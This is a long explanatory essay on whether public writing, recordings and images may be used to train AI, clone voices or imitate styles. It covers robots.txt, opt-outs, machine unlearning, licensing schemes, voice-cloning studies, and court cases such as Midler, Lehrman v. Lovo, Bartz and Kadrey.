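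TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI bots for access, reports in *State of the AI Bots* that the share of AI bot requests bypassing robots.txt rose from 3.3% at the end of 2024 to 13.26% in the second quarter of 2025. By the fourth quarter it was 30%, according to Digiday. TollBit benefits if publishers think robots.txt is failing, and its totals mix training crawlers with bots that fetch a page because a user has just asked a chatbot about it. PPC Land (2026) reports a later TollBit figure for Europe, where about 15% of such page-fetching agents reached pages that the site had disallowed, but that figure does not cover training crawlers.

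Even a developer that always obeyed robots.txt could get the text elsewhere. The file covers only direct scraping of the site, so it does not protect a copy of Mira's post on someone else's page. In a 2024 position paper, OpenAI called robots.txt an incomplete solution because many creators do not control the websites where their work appears.

People who appear on other people's sites have even less control. Mira's friend can block or allow AI crawlers on the page with Mira's photograph without asking her. The registry decides whether to allow them on her business entry. A podcast hosting service usually controls the robots.txt file for the pages it serves, so Mira may not be able to set the crawler rules for her own recordings.

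### Objecting to a company

An objection form lets a person deal directly with the developer. Before Meta began training on Europeans' public posts in May 2025, it sent users notices with a link to such a form, and users did not have to give reasons for objecting. An objection made after training began can affect only future training, since Meta cannot easily remove posts from a finished model.

There seems to be no public count of how many people objected. The survey that noyb commissioned suggests that many users had not heard of the plan or had not noticed the notification, so a large share probably never considered filling in the objection form.

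Meta warns that even after someone objects through the form, it may still use information about her if another user posts a picture of her or mentions her in a caption. To exclude those posts, Meta would have to recognise her in them. A general do-not-train list of people would have the same problem, because a developer would need a copy of Mira's face to find and exclude pictures of her. Matching her name would be easier, but would also exclude everyone who shares it.

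On its form for removing personal data from ChatGPT's answers, OpenAI asks for examples of prompts that produce the data. Mira would have to find the problem before she could report it, and repeat the process with every developer. For her own 300 posts, she can at least give a web address that a developer could exclude from its next dataset.

### Taking data out of a finished model

The surest way to remove someone's data from a model is to delete the data and retrain the model from scratch. For a large model this is far too expensive to do for one person, so a developer that accepts Mira's request will more likely leave her post out of the next model and keep selling the current one. Regulators have occasionally made companies delete models. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete face-recognition models it had built from users' photographs,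 but individuals cannot demand this as a routine service.

Machine unlearning is an attempt to get the effect of retraining by adjusting the finished model. The developer typically trains the model to be less likely to produce the unwanted text, while also training it on other text so that it keeps its general abilities.

In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues applied several unlearning methods to models that had learned a set of news articles or the Harry Potter books, then measured how much of that knowledge remained. Methods designed to protect a model's general abilities left an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge in place. When the researchers rounded the weights to a coarser scale, as people routinely do to run models on cheaper hardware, the figure rose to 83%. Unlearning had changed the weights so little that they often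 rounded to the same values as the original model's weights.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found a similar weakness. They retrained models on some of the facts that unlearning was supposed to have removed, then tested them on other such facts that nobody could guess from the first group. On this second group, the models recovered 88% of their accuracy from before unlearning.

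Both experiments need access to the weights, which users of a commercial chatbot don't have. Unlearning may therefore be good enough for a company that keeps its model on its own servers. If the company has published the weights, people can keep using earlier copies. The experiments also used books, articles and large sets of facts, so it is less clear how well unlearning would work on a single post. Removing a model's ability to recognise Mira's writing would be harder still, because no particular passage contains that ability.

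The easiest option is an output filter, a separate program that blocks certain answers without changing the model. In late 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT stopped whenever it was about to write certain names, including "David Mayer" and "Jonathan Turley", the name of a law professor. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name Mayer by mistake. A name filter affects everyone who shares the name, and it would miss an answer that described Mira's illness and her podcast without naming her. But it can work within hours, so it is useful as a first response to a harmful output.

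### Paying for the data

Under a voluntary licence, a developer pays for permission, and the owner may refuse. In 2024, for example, the publisher HarperCollins offered some of its non-fiction authors $2,500 each to let an AI company train on a title for three years, and included only books whose authors agreed. Such deals suit publishers and large platforms such as Reddit, which licenses its users' posts in bulk, but few developers would negotiate with a single food blogger.

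Under collective licensing, authors join a society that negotiates for all of them and divides the money, as music societies do for radio play. In an extended version, the society can also license the work of non-members, who can normally opt out.

Under all of these schemes, the money goes to the rights holder, who is often not the person described. If HarperCollins licensed a memoir, the author would be paid but her former husband would not. Mira's friend could license the photograph of Mira and keep the fee.

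*One Nation One License One Payment* (2025), from a committee set up by India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT), proposed that India go further, with a mandatory licence. Developers could train on any copyrighted work they had lawful access to, and rights holders could not withhold their works. Developers would pay a percentage of the revenue from AI systems trained on copyrighted material. A government-appointed committee would set the rates, which could be challenged in court. A single non-profit body would collect the money and pass it to copyright societies. Authors who belonged to no society could claim a share if they registered their works.

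The proposal pleased neither side of the industry. Most technology companies had asked for a blanket exception with no payment, and the content companies all wanted voluntary licences. Nasscom, the technology industry's association, dissented from the committee's recommendation and argued that training should be free, with a machine-readable opt-out for works on the open web.

The proposal seems to have stalled. The government extended the public consultation to 6 February 2026, according to Storyboard18's *DPIIT extends consultation on generative AI–copyright framework till February 6* (2026). A second working paper was due that month, but Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reported in October that it had not been prepared.

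In July 2026, the Delhi High Court refused the news agency ANI a temporary injunction against OpenAI. According to Thyagarajan's *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*, Justice Amit Bansal provisionally found OpenAI's training to be fair dealing, which needs no licence, and thought that developing a language model would be "economically unviable" if it required licences from many sources. The ruling is not final, but if the courts keep to this view, Indian developers will not have to pay unless Parliament changes the law.

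The mandatory licence would pay Mira a little if she registered her posts, but it would not let her keep the one about her illness out of training. LiveLaw's *The Flaws In India's Approach To Copyright Reform For AI* objects that the licence would also cover leaked personal data on the open web. A copyright licence does not replace the consent that India's privacy act requires for such data. However, a developer that had paid for everything it could lawfully access might easily assume it needed no further permission.

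### Opt-in or opt-out

An opt-out rule lets a developer train on a page until someone refuses, while an opt-in rule requires permission first. The Indian committee gave good reasons to distrust opt-outs. Small creators may not know they can refuse and cannot check whether anyone complied, and a copy that has lost its metadata no longer includes the refusal. An opt-out rule also makes creators do the work. Mira would have to follow every new crawler and policy change, while a developer could build one system for respecting refusals and spread the cost over millions of customers.

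An opt-in rule would shift that work to developers, who would have far too much of it to do for a web scrape. Developers would lose nearly all the pages whose owners never replied, including most of what people write in smaller languages. Large publishers could still sell licences, so models might learn mainly from those publishers' material.

Opt-out and opt-in rules differ most for people who never learn that they have a choice, since only an opt-out rule includes them in training. Lawenda's figures suggest that this is most people. A Shoptet shop owner who has never opened the settings page appears to refuse training, and the owner of a similar Squarespace site appears to allow it, but neither has decided anything. Lawenda adds that it is legally unsettled whether a platform's default counts as the rights holder's own reservation.

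Since the default will decide most cases, it should depend on how much harm it would do if it were wrong. Someone who wrote a soup recipe loses very little if a developer trains on it when she would have refused, so an opt-out is defensible there, provided it works and developers respect it. Someone who wrote an account of an illness could be hurt by a later output and could not reliably have the text removed. Developers should need her permission to train on that account, and also to build a product that imitates her.

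Neither rule protects the person in the data when someone else makes the choice. Mira's friend could opt in a photograph of Mira, and whoever uploaded the picture of the child in the hospital bed could do the same. Only the developer can protect these people, by leaving out such material whether or not anyone has objected.

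## May a public recording be used to copy a person's voice?

A cloning system can copy Mira's voice from a short clip of any of her 40 public podcast episodes, even if no developer ever trained on the podcast. Whether this is legal depends mainly on laws about a person's identity, and under most of those laws, it matters little how the recording became public.

### How voice cloning works

A typical voice-cloning system consists mainly of a speaker encoder, which turns a recording into a list of numbers called a speaker embedding, and a generator, which turns text into speech. Developers train the encoder on recordings of many people until clips of the same person produce similar lists and clips of different people produce dissimilar ones. They usually compare two lists using cosine similarity, which treats each list as an arrow and equals 1 when the arrows point the same way.

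*An Exploration of ECAPA-TDNN and x-vector Speaker Representations in Zero-shot Multi-speaker TTS* (2025) describes how YourTTS connects the two parts. During training, the generator receives a text and the embedding of the person who read it aloud, and learns to produce speech that matches both. An optional step runs the new speech back through the encoder and penalises the generator if the result differs too much from the original speaker's embedding. After training on enough speakers, the generator also works with embeddings of people outside the training data. A user supplies a clip of a new person, the encoder converts it into an embedding, and the generator reads any text in roughly that person's voice. Rules about training data and rules about cloning therefore protect different people.

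*DS-TTS* (2025) describes a system that can copy a voice from a single audio sample. *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained with reference clips of 1 to 60 seconds, and its encoder reduces a voice to 192 numbers. The system in *Confucius4-TTS* (2026) needs no transcript of the clip and can make the voice speak another language.

An embedding can contain more than the voice. According to *ZONOS2 Technical Report* (2026), the embedding in an earlier model also recorded background noise, the exact words in the clip and where the pauses fell. The developers therefore added a mathematical transformation that mostly keeps what distinguishes one speaker from another.

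### Can listeners tell?

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 volunteers with a cheap commercial service from ElevenLabs. They had 304 listeners hear pairs of clips and judge whether the same person was speaking, without knowing that some clips were synthetic. Another 300 heard single clips and judged whether each voice was real.

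In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) played 50 listeners in Britain one sentence from each of 40 people and one from each person's clone. They made each clone from about four minutes of the person's speech. They then repeated the test with another 50 listeners and added generic synthetic voices.

*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) reports the experiment closest to Mira's situation. Tang and Groh used a commercial system to clone the voices of 100 American public figures from YouTube interviews and podcasts, then asked 1,290 listeners whether pairs of clips came from the same person.

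| Study | What listeners judged | "Yes" for clones | "Yes" for real recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | Same person as in another clip? | 83% (median listener) | 100% (median listener) |
| Tang and Groh | Same person as in another clip? | 59% | 69% |
| Barrington and colleagues | A real human voice? | 39% | 67% |
| Lavan and colleagues, first test | A real human voice? | 58% | 62% |
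| Lavan and colleagues, second test | A real human voice? | 70% | 72% |

Clones seem to fail often, given the 59% figure, but the same listeners also failed to match two real recordings of one person 31% of the time. People sound different from one interview to the next, so a clone can fall within a speaker's normal range without being perfect.

The British listeners could hardly tell clones from people, but Lavan and colleagues had removed breaths, clicks and background noise from all the clips, which may have taken away useful clues. The American listeners heard less heavily edited clips and did somewhat better, especially with longer ones.

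These were mostly strangers' voices. In about 78% of Tang and Groh's trials, the listener did not correctly name the speaker, and earlier research they cite suggests that people match familiar voices more reliably. Mira's sister might therefore notice a clone that would fool a listener who has heard two episodes. But a scam call comes with a frightening story and little time to think. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) tested scam scripts on 22 people, who correctly classified voices as human or synthetic only 37.5% of the time. This is weak evidence about how well a copy of a relative's voice would work, because the study had so few listeners and used two stock AI voices instead of clones.

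### Sound-alikes before AI

American courts dealt with copied voices long before AI. In the 1980s Ford's advertising agency wanted Bette Midler to sing in a car commercial. Her agent refused, so the agency hired one of her former backing singers and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as possible. The agency had a licence to use the song, and the commercial did not use Midler's name or picture.

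In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), the Ninth Circuit ruled for Midler, holding that a company commits a wrong under California law if it deliberately imitates a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. This rule is part of California's right of publicity. Anyone could buy Midler's record and learn to sing like her, but that did not entitle Ford to use an imitation of her voice in an advertisement.

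The same court applied the rule in *Waits v. Frito-Lay* (1992). Tom Waits, a singer with a famously rough voice, had publicly refused to do commercials. Frito-Lay advertised its crisps with a singer who had performed Waits's songs for years and could imitate him closely. The court upheld $375,000 in damages for the misuse of his voice and $2 million in punitive damages.

The rule excludes most ordinary people because it protects only distinctive, widely known voices, and it applies only to deliberate, commercial imitation. Section 3344 of California's Civil Code also protects people, famous or not, against knowing use of their voice in products or advertising. But the *Midler* court held that the statute covers only a person's actual voice, so Ford's use of another singer did not violate it. A clone is hard to classify under that distinction because it is a new sound that the system derives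 from a recording of the person's actual voice.

### Lehrman v. Lovo

The first major American ruling on commercial voice clones concerned two voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, who sued the voice-over company Lovo in New York. *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc* (Oetken, 2025), the judge's decision on Lovo's request to dismiss the case, sets out the actors' allegations, which the court had to treat as true at that stage.

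Lovo's staff approached both actors anonymously through the freelance marketplace Fiverr. They told Lehrman that his recordings were for research only, and told Sage that hers were test scripts for internal use. Lovo paid Lehrman $1,200 and Sage $400. Later the two heard a podcast narrated by a synthetic voice that sounded exactly like Lehrman's. Lovo was selling his voice to subscribers as "Kyle Snow" and Sage's as "Sally Coleman". Kyle Snow appeared to be the software's default voice, so customers may have used it in thousands of projects.

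In July 2025 Oetken let the contract claims proceed because the Fiverr messages could count as a written agreement restricting how Lovo used the recordings. He also allowed claims under New York's consumer protection law and under sections 50 and 51 of its Civil Rights Law, which restrict commercial use of a living person's identity, including their voice, without written consent.

The federal trademark claims failed. Trademark law protects signs that tell buyers who made a product, and Oetken reasoned that the actors' voices were mainly the product itself. He compared them to photographs of the baseball player Babe Ruth in a calendar, which showed what the calendar contained, not who had made it. He also worried that if a voice worked like a trademark, Lehrman might be able to sue a newcomer whose natural voice happened to sound like his. The false advertising claim failed too, partly because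 Lovo had openly marketed the voices as clones.

Most of the copyright claims also failed. *Fundamental Copyright Principles Underscored in AI Context* (2025), by the law firm Crowell, explains that copyright protects a particular recording, not the attributes of the voice in it. The US statute expressly allows others to make a new recording that imitates the original's sounds. Pollock Cohen (2025), the actors' lawyers, reported that one copyright claim survived and that the judge let the actors rewrite another.

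Lehrman and Sage had given Lovo private recordings in exchange for promises. Someone who clones a podcaster from public episodes has usually promised her nothing, so she would have no such contract claim. But the Civil Rights Law does not require a promise. It does not require fame either, so it is more useful than *Midler* to someone with a small audience.

The case may never reach a final judgment. Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026) reported that Oetken paused it in May 2026 after Lovo filed for bankruptcy. The company estimated its assets at about $245,000, so a large group of voice actors could recover little even if they won.

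### David Greene and accidental resemblance

Lovo admitted that it made its clones from the actors' recordings. Google and David Greene, a former host of the American radio programme *Morning Edition*, dispute the source of a voice in Google's NotebookLM, which can turn a user's documents into a podcast with two synthetic hosts. Greene is suing Google because he believes the male host's voice is a copy of his. Ha (2026), in *Longtime NPR host David Greene sues Google over NotebookLM voice*, reports that friends, relatives and colleagues wrote to Greene about the resemblance, which he says includes his intonation and his use of "uh".

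In *Greene v. Google* (complaint of 23 January 2026), Greene alleges that Google trained NotebookLM on his recordings without permission. He relies on section 3344, the common-law right of publicity, unfair competition and unjust enrichment. According to Android Authority's *NotebookLM under fire* (2026), Google called the suit "baseless" and said it based the voice on a professional actor it had paid.

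Google moved the case to federal court, arguing that only copyright law applied. The law firm Vondran Legal reports that Judge Charles Breyer sent it back to the California courts on 23 July 2026. According to BSF, the firm representing Greene, Breyer found that the claims concerned misuse of Greene's personal attributes. He did not decide whether Google had copied anyone.

Resemblance alone is weak evidence of copying. Tang and Groh also paired real recordings of different public figures matched by gender, broad age group and accent group, and participants wrongly judged the two to be the same person in 26% of responses. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) points out that a voice is not unique in the way a fingerprint is. Millions of people speak American English, so a pleasant male radio voice will sound like somebody's.

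If Google hired an actor who happened to sound like Greene, Greene should lose, because the actor has as much right to his natural voice as Greene does. If Google chose the actor because he sounded like Greene, or directed him to sound like Greene, the case would be close to *Midler*. If engineers used Greene's recordings to shape the voice, he would have a good argument that Google used his actual voice. If Greene was one of thousands of speakers in the training data and his recordings had no noticeable effect on the host's voice, he might have a complaint about training but not about imitation.

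Only Google's records are likely to show which of these happened. A person who suspects that a company has cloned her voice therefore needs a court to order the company to disclose its records.

### New laws on voice and likeness

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects every individual's voice, actual or simulated, so it lacks the gap that *Midler* left in California's statute. It also makes people liable for distributing software whose primary purpose is to produce someone's voice or likeness without authorisation. The maker of a general voice generator could avoid this part of the Act by showing that most customers clone their own voices or use licensed ones.

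The NO FAKES Act would create a similar right nationwide. *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage* (McDermott, 2026) reports that the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved it on 18 June 2026. Its sponsor, Marsha Blackburn, wants it to protect "students and everyday Americans" as well as artists, according to Ripon Advance's *Senate Judiciary Committee passes Blackburn’s bipartisan NO FAKES Act* (2026). But Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports that Senator Ted Cruz alone blocked it on 30 September. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

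One risk of creating a property right in a voice is that people may sell it. In *Lovo*, Oetken mentioned Jacques Cousteau, who had assigned his intellectual property to a society that later stopped his granddaughter from using his name and likeness in her business. The 2025 version of the NO FAKES Act addressed this by barring living people from transferring the right and limiting most licences to ten years.

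Denmark's government published a draft amendment to its copyright law in July 2025 and planned to bring it into force on 31 March 2026. Under the draft, nobody could publish a realistic digital imitation of a person's appearance or voice without consent, and the protection would last until 50 years after the person's death. The draft would exempt satire and social criticism unless the imitation amounted to seriously harmful misinformation. It would regulate only publication, so it would not stop anyone from training an AI model on a recording or making a clone in private.

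### Personality rights in India

Indian judges have developed personality rights case by case. In September 2023 the Delhi High Court ordered several companies and websites to stop using the actor Anil Kapoor's name, image and voice, including through AI. In 2024 the singer Arijit Singh went to the Bombay High Court over tools that could convert any recording into his voice. The judge considered that merely offering such a tool without Singh's permission violated his rights. The same court granted the singer Asha Bhosle similar protection in 2025.

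All three orders were interim, and the judges made them without a full trial. The orders also protect celebrities, whose identities have an obvious commercial value. It is uncertain whether an Indian court would give a small podcaster the same protection.

The Delhi High Court recognised a limit to these rights in 2023, when it refused to stop a fantasy sports company from using cricketers' names and match statistics. It reasoned that nobody can own publicly available facts. This is the most reasonable form of the argument that public availability amounts to a licence. It covers a cricketer's batting average but not a synthetic speech in his voice, because the speech reports no fact about him.

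### When is a voice biometric data?

The GDPR defines biometric data more narrowly than personal data. Under Article 4, it is data that results from specific technical processing of someone's physical or behavioural characteristics and allows or confirms their unique identification. An ordinary podcast file does not meet this definition, but a speaker embedding may, because software extracts it from the voice and can use it to recognise the speaker.

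The stricter rules in Article 9 apply to biometric data only when it is processed to identify someone uniquely. A bank does this when it compares a caller's embedding with a stored one. A company that uses an embedding to generate speech can argue that it is not identifying anybody, because it already knows whose voice it is copying.

This reading is plausible, but it gives odd results. The same list of numbers can be used both to clone a voice and to recognise a speaker. Barrington and colleagues, for example, used embeddings from a speaker-recognition model to find similar-sounding volunteers for their experiment. A company could therefore store thousands of embeddings for cloning under the ordinary rules, and the stricter rules would apply once it used those embeddings to recognise callers. Even under the ordinary rules, the company would need the safeguards that the EDPB expects of voice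 generators.

### Harms and legitimate uses

The best-known misuse of a voice clone took little money or skill. Barrington and colleagues recount that in January 2024, tens of thousands of Democratic voters in New Hampshire received a call in a clone of President Biden's voice telling them not to vote in the primary. A political consultant, Steven Kramer, had paid a magician $150 to make the audio with a service that cost as little as $5 a month. Regulators fined Kramer $6 million, though a jury later acquitted him of criminal charges.

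Biden could deny the message on national television, but an ordinary person may not learn that a scammer used a copy of her voice to ask her parents for money until they have paid. She is wronged even if nobody loses money, because other people now believe she said something she never said. The same is true of an otherwise harmless fake, such as an invented episode in which Mira praises a brand of saucepan.

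Clones also threaten voice actors' income, since Lovo's service was meant to replace them at a fraction of the price. Any synthetic voice can replace an actor, including one that resembles nobody. But Lavan and colleagues found that listeners took generic synthetic voices for human only about 40% of the time, far less often than clones. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to copy real people, although generic voices may have improved since the October 2024 test.

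Speakers mostly agree to the most valuable uses of voice cloning. People who have lost their speech can use a device that talks in a voice close to their old one. An actor can license a translated version of her performance that uses her own voice instead of someone else's. A public recording can be a very good source for both, and requiring the speaker's consent would do little to hinder these uses.

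Satire needs an exception to any consent requirement because its targets would often refuse. Human impressionists do not need permission, and politicians should not be able to veto jokes about themselves. But listeners know when they are hearing an impressionist, while a realistic clone can circulate without the sketch it came from. The best exception would cover satire and criticism that listeners are unlikely to mistake for the real person, for example because the recording itself says it is synthetic. A notice on the original web page would not be enough, since people share clips without it.

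Realistic voice clones should generally require the speaker's consent, with an exception for satire and criticism. This should apply even when the source recording was public, because a host who puts a podcast online is inviting people to hear what she said and hasn't agreed to have her voice used to say something else.

### What follows for Mira's podcast

Any one of Mira's 40 episodes contains enough speech to clone her. What she could do about it depends on where she lives.

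In California, she is probably not well known enough to win under *Midler*. Section 3344 does not require fame, but she would have to persuade a court that a clone counts as her actual voice. She would have a better case in New York, if the use was commercial, or in Tennessee, where the law expressly covers simulations. In the EU she could rely on the GDPR, especially against a company that had taken no precautions against misuse. In India the privacy act does not protect recordings that she published herself, so she would have to ask a court to give her the rights that courts have given famous singers.

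None of these laws would help her against another podcaster who naturally sounds like her. She should keep her original recordings and any messages from companies that asked for samples, because she might have to prove where a suspicious voice came from.

Mira's guests are in the same position. They agreed to appear on a cookery podcast, and she cannot license their voices to a cloning company. She can license her own, and if her illness took away her speech, the 40 episodes would be an excellent source for a synthetic voice that she controlled.

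## May public writings and artworks be used to copy a person's style?

Copyright law does not stop people from writing like someone else, so Mira's readers may pick up habits from her prose, as she did from other food writers. But a company can now fine-tune a model on one author's books for about $80 and get passages that readers prefer to a trained human writer's imitation. Whether that freedom should extend to such a product is a newer question, and courts have only begun to address parts of it.

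### What a model can learn of a style

Some of a writer's style can be counted. Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, measured the styles of 400 ordinary writers with two standard lists of features. One list sorts words into linguistic and psychological categories, and the other covers vocabulary and sentence patterns. Using only these counts, a program correctly identified which of 100 bloggers wrote a post 34% of the time, compared with 1% for random guessing.

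Other parts of a style are hard to list, such as what a writer notices in a room or how long she delays a joke. A model can learn them without a list, because any habit that makes an author's next word more predictable can help in training.

When a user pastes samples of an author's writing into a prompt, the model's own habits interfere with the imitation. Many readers now recognize these habits, which include clichés, needless explanation, and relentless politeness. Fine-tuning can weaken them because it changes the model's weights.

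### The experiment with fifty authors

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon compared the two methods. They chose 50 award-winning authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood, and recruited 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes. The writers earned $75 for each passage of up to 450 words in a given author's style. They received 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the author's voice and detailed instructions about content, and had no time limit.

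In the prompting condition, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same material. This produced 150 pairs, each with one human passage and one AI passage.

For the fine-tuning condition, the researchers bought the complete works of 30 of the authors, all living, and cut them into excerpts of 250 to 650 words. GPT-4o described what happened in each excerpt. The researchers then trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to turn the descriptions back into the excerpts. Since a description already supplies the events and characters, the model mostly has to learn how the author would write them. The researchers kept the test passages out of the training data and checked that the outputs did not repeat the books.

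The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers judged the pairs, but no writer judged their own work. None of them knew which passages came from AI. They chose the better-written passage or, when shown the author's original, the one closer to its style.

| Readers and question | Prompting: odds ratio | Prompting: chose AI | Fine-tuning: odds ratio | Fine-tuning: chose AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
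| Trained writers, closer in style | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| Trained writers, better written | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| General readers, closer in style | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |
| General readers, better written | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |

An odds ratio above 1 favours AI. The ratios sound more lopsided than the choices were. The one for trained writers judging style after fine-tuning is 8.16, but they picked the AI passage about three times for every time they picked the human one. The ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human passage, and in a two-way choice this gives the square of the ordinary odds. (The percentages for fine-tuning are the study's own estimates, and those for prompting follow from its ratios by the same arithmetic.)

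Pangram, a program that detects AI text, flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The trained writers were less likely to choose a prompted passage the more strongly Pangram marked it as AI. Clichés accounted for about a sixth of that effect in prompted passages and almost none of it in fine-tuned ones.

Fine-tuning and generating 100,000 words of raw text cost a median of $81 per author. The human writers would have charged $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. The comparison understates the cost of using AI, because somebody would still have to turn the raw text into a coherent book.

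Readers in the experiment compared AI with other people imitating Margaret Atwood, so the results do not show that they prefer AI to Atwood herself. Those people had 20 excerpts, while the fine-tuned model had everything she had published. Each fine-tuned model also contributed only one passage, and no passage had to sustain a plot. General readers hardly agreed with one another about quality, so their average preference covers a wide range of tastes. Still, the trained writers' preferences changed so sharply between the two conditions that fine-tuning very probably caused most of the improvement.

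Two later results point the same way but add little independent support. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports the same reversal among expert readers, but its experiment is so similar that it is safer not to count it as a separate replication. Its new contribution is a set of interviews in which many writers, after learning that they had preferred the AI's work, began to locate the value of writing in the process and intention rather than in the finished text. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a blind New York Times quiz in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred AI passages. That is close to an even split, and the readers chose to take part.

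### Imitating ordinary people

The evidence suggests that AI is worse at imitating writers like Mira than Nobel laureates. Wang and colleagues gave six models five samples of a person's writing and a summary of another text by the same person, then asked them to write that text in the person's style. They also trained a separate program to judge whether two texts share an author, and used it to compare the results with the originals.

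The program accepted only 17 to 21% of the blog imitations, compared with 95 to 97% of the news imitations. But it also accepted at least 93% of the news imitations when the models were given no samples, so the subject matter probably explains most of that success. Giving the models up to ten samples barely helped.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better, since some are good at recognising an author from a single text. No human readers took part. More importantly, Wang and colleagues did not test fine-tuning, because most people have too little writing for it and a separate model for every user would cost too much.

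Mira may have written enough for a model to imitate her style. Chakrabarty and colleagues found no link between the amount of an author's text and the quality of the imitation. But their smallest collection held nearly 900,000 tokens, judging by the price they give of $25 per million. If Mira's 300 posts average 600 words, they come to about 240,000 tokens. Fine-tuning on them would cost around $6, but we can only guess whether the result would sound like her.

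### Why copyright leaves style alone

Copyright protects expression, which includes an author's sentences and sometimes the details of a plot or character, but not ideas or methods. Mira might have a claim if a model retold her post about her grandmother's stew anecdote by anecdote with the words changed, but not if it wrote a new post about a different stew that opened with a short, grumpy sentence like the ones she writes.

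Copyright does not protect style, and there is a practical reason for this. Copyright usually lasts until 70 years after the author's death, so a writer who owned a style could stop everyone else from using it for a century. Courts would also find it hard to say where one style ends and another begins. Chakrabarty and colleagues accept that style is not protected. If a thousand people read Barbara Cartland and then write romances, they compete with her but do not infringe her copyright.

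Visual artists are in the same position, or a worse one when they don't hold the rights to their own work. Andy Baio's *Invasive Diffusion* (2022) describes how a stranger fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion on 32 pictures by the illustrator Hollie Mengert and released the resulting model under her name. Mengert had drawn many of the pictures for clients such as Disney, who held the rights, so she could not have licensed those pictures herself, even though the model copied her style.

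Authors who object to imitation therefore usually sue developers over the copying involved in downloading their books and training on them. In the United States the main defence is fair use. Courts consider the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the original. A use is more likely to qualify if it is transformative, meaning that it has a new purpose or character.

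### Bartz and Kadrey

Two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on this defence in the same week of June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, three authors had sued Anthropic over millions of books that it had either downloaded from pirate sites or bought and scanned. They did not allege that Claude had shown users any infringing text, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary of the case.

Judge William Alsup held that Anthropic's training of its models on authors' works was fair use. IPWatchdog's *Judge Calls Anthropic’s Training of LLMs with Authors’ Works ‘Quintessentially Transformative’* (2025) quotes his comparison of the models to "any reader aspiring to be a writer". The law firm Schwabe reports that, in his view, Claude's output used only "grammar, composition, and style" distilled from thousands of works, and copyright did not protect these elements.

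He did not excuse the piracy. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, the largest copyright settlement in US history according to AI Law Wiki's *Bartz v Anthropic PBC*. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) dates the settlement's approval to July 2026. The settlement does not put a price on style, because the remaining dispute was about how Anthropic had obtained the books.

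Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025) two days after Alsup's ruling. Thirteen authors had sued Meta for training its Llama models on pirated copies of their books. Chhabria agreed that training was transformative but thought that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances because of what he called market dilution. A model can produce enormous numbers of competing books, and each sale they take from a human author weakens the incentive to write, even if they copy nobody's sentences.

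Alsup had dismissed this kind of harm, comparing AI training to teaching schoolchildren to write well, which also leads to competing works. Chhabria called the analogy inapt because no pupil can generate countless books in a fraction of the usual time.

Meta won anyway because the authors had hardly argued dilution and offered no evidence of it. Meta's expert testified that Llama 3's release had no discernible effect on sales of their books. Nobody could get Llama to reproduce more than 50 words from any of the books. Chhabria also rejected the claim that Meta had deprived the authors of licence fees for training. Every fair use costs the owner a possible fee, so counting that loss would decide every case for the owner in advance.

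He listed what future plaintiffs would need to show: that the model can produce competing books, that those books compete in the plaintiff's own market, that they reduce sales, and that the harm is worse than it would be if developers could not copy such books. Chakrabarty and colleagues say that their findings are relevant to all four. The findings help most with the last, because the difference between the results of prompting and fine-tuning gives a rough measure of what copying one author's works adds. They provide little evidence about sales, because nobody in the experiment bought anything.

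Chhabria is right that a classroom is a poor comparison for a machine that can supply the whole market. But his last condition is hard to meet for general models. Without Mira's blog, or any one novelist's books, a general model would write about as well as before, so no single author can trace the harm to the copying of her own work. The law professor Matthew Sag makes a related objection in his brief in the *OpenAI* litigation, *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), where he calls dilution a speculative collective harm that individual rights are ill-suited to address.

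The objection is much weaker when a company fine-tunes a model on one author, because the model could not imitate her well without her works. The US Copyright Office, quoted by Chakrabarty and colleagues, observed that fine-tuning usually narrows what a model can do and may bring it closer to the original purpose of the works. Chakrabarty and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on one author's books to produce emulations should not be fair use. None of the judges has ruled on such a model, but it is probably the strongest case for a dilution claim.

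### What later courts have said

The first federal appeals court ruling on AI training came on 29 September 2026, in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026). Judge Montgomery-Reeves wrote that the start-up ROSS had not made fair use of headnotes from Westlaw, a legal research service. Westlaw's editors write these short summaries of points of law. ROSS's contractors turned thousands of them into questions, which ROSS used to train a search engine that returned passages from judges' opinions.

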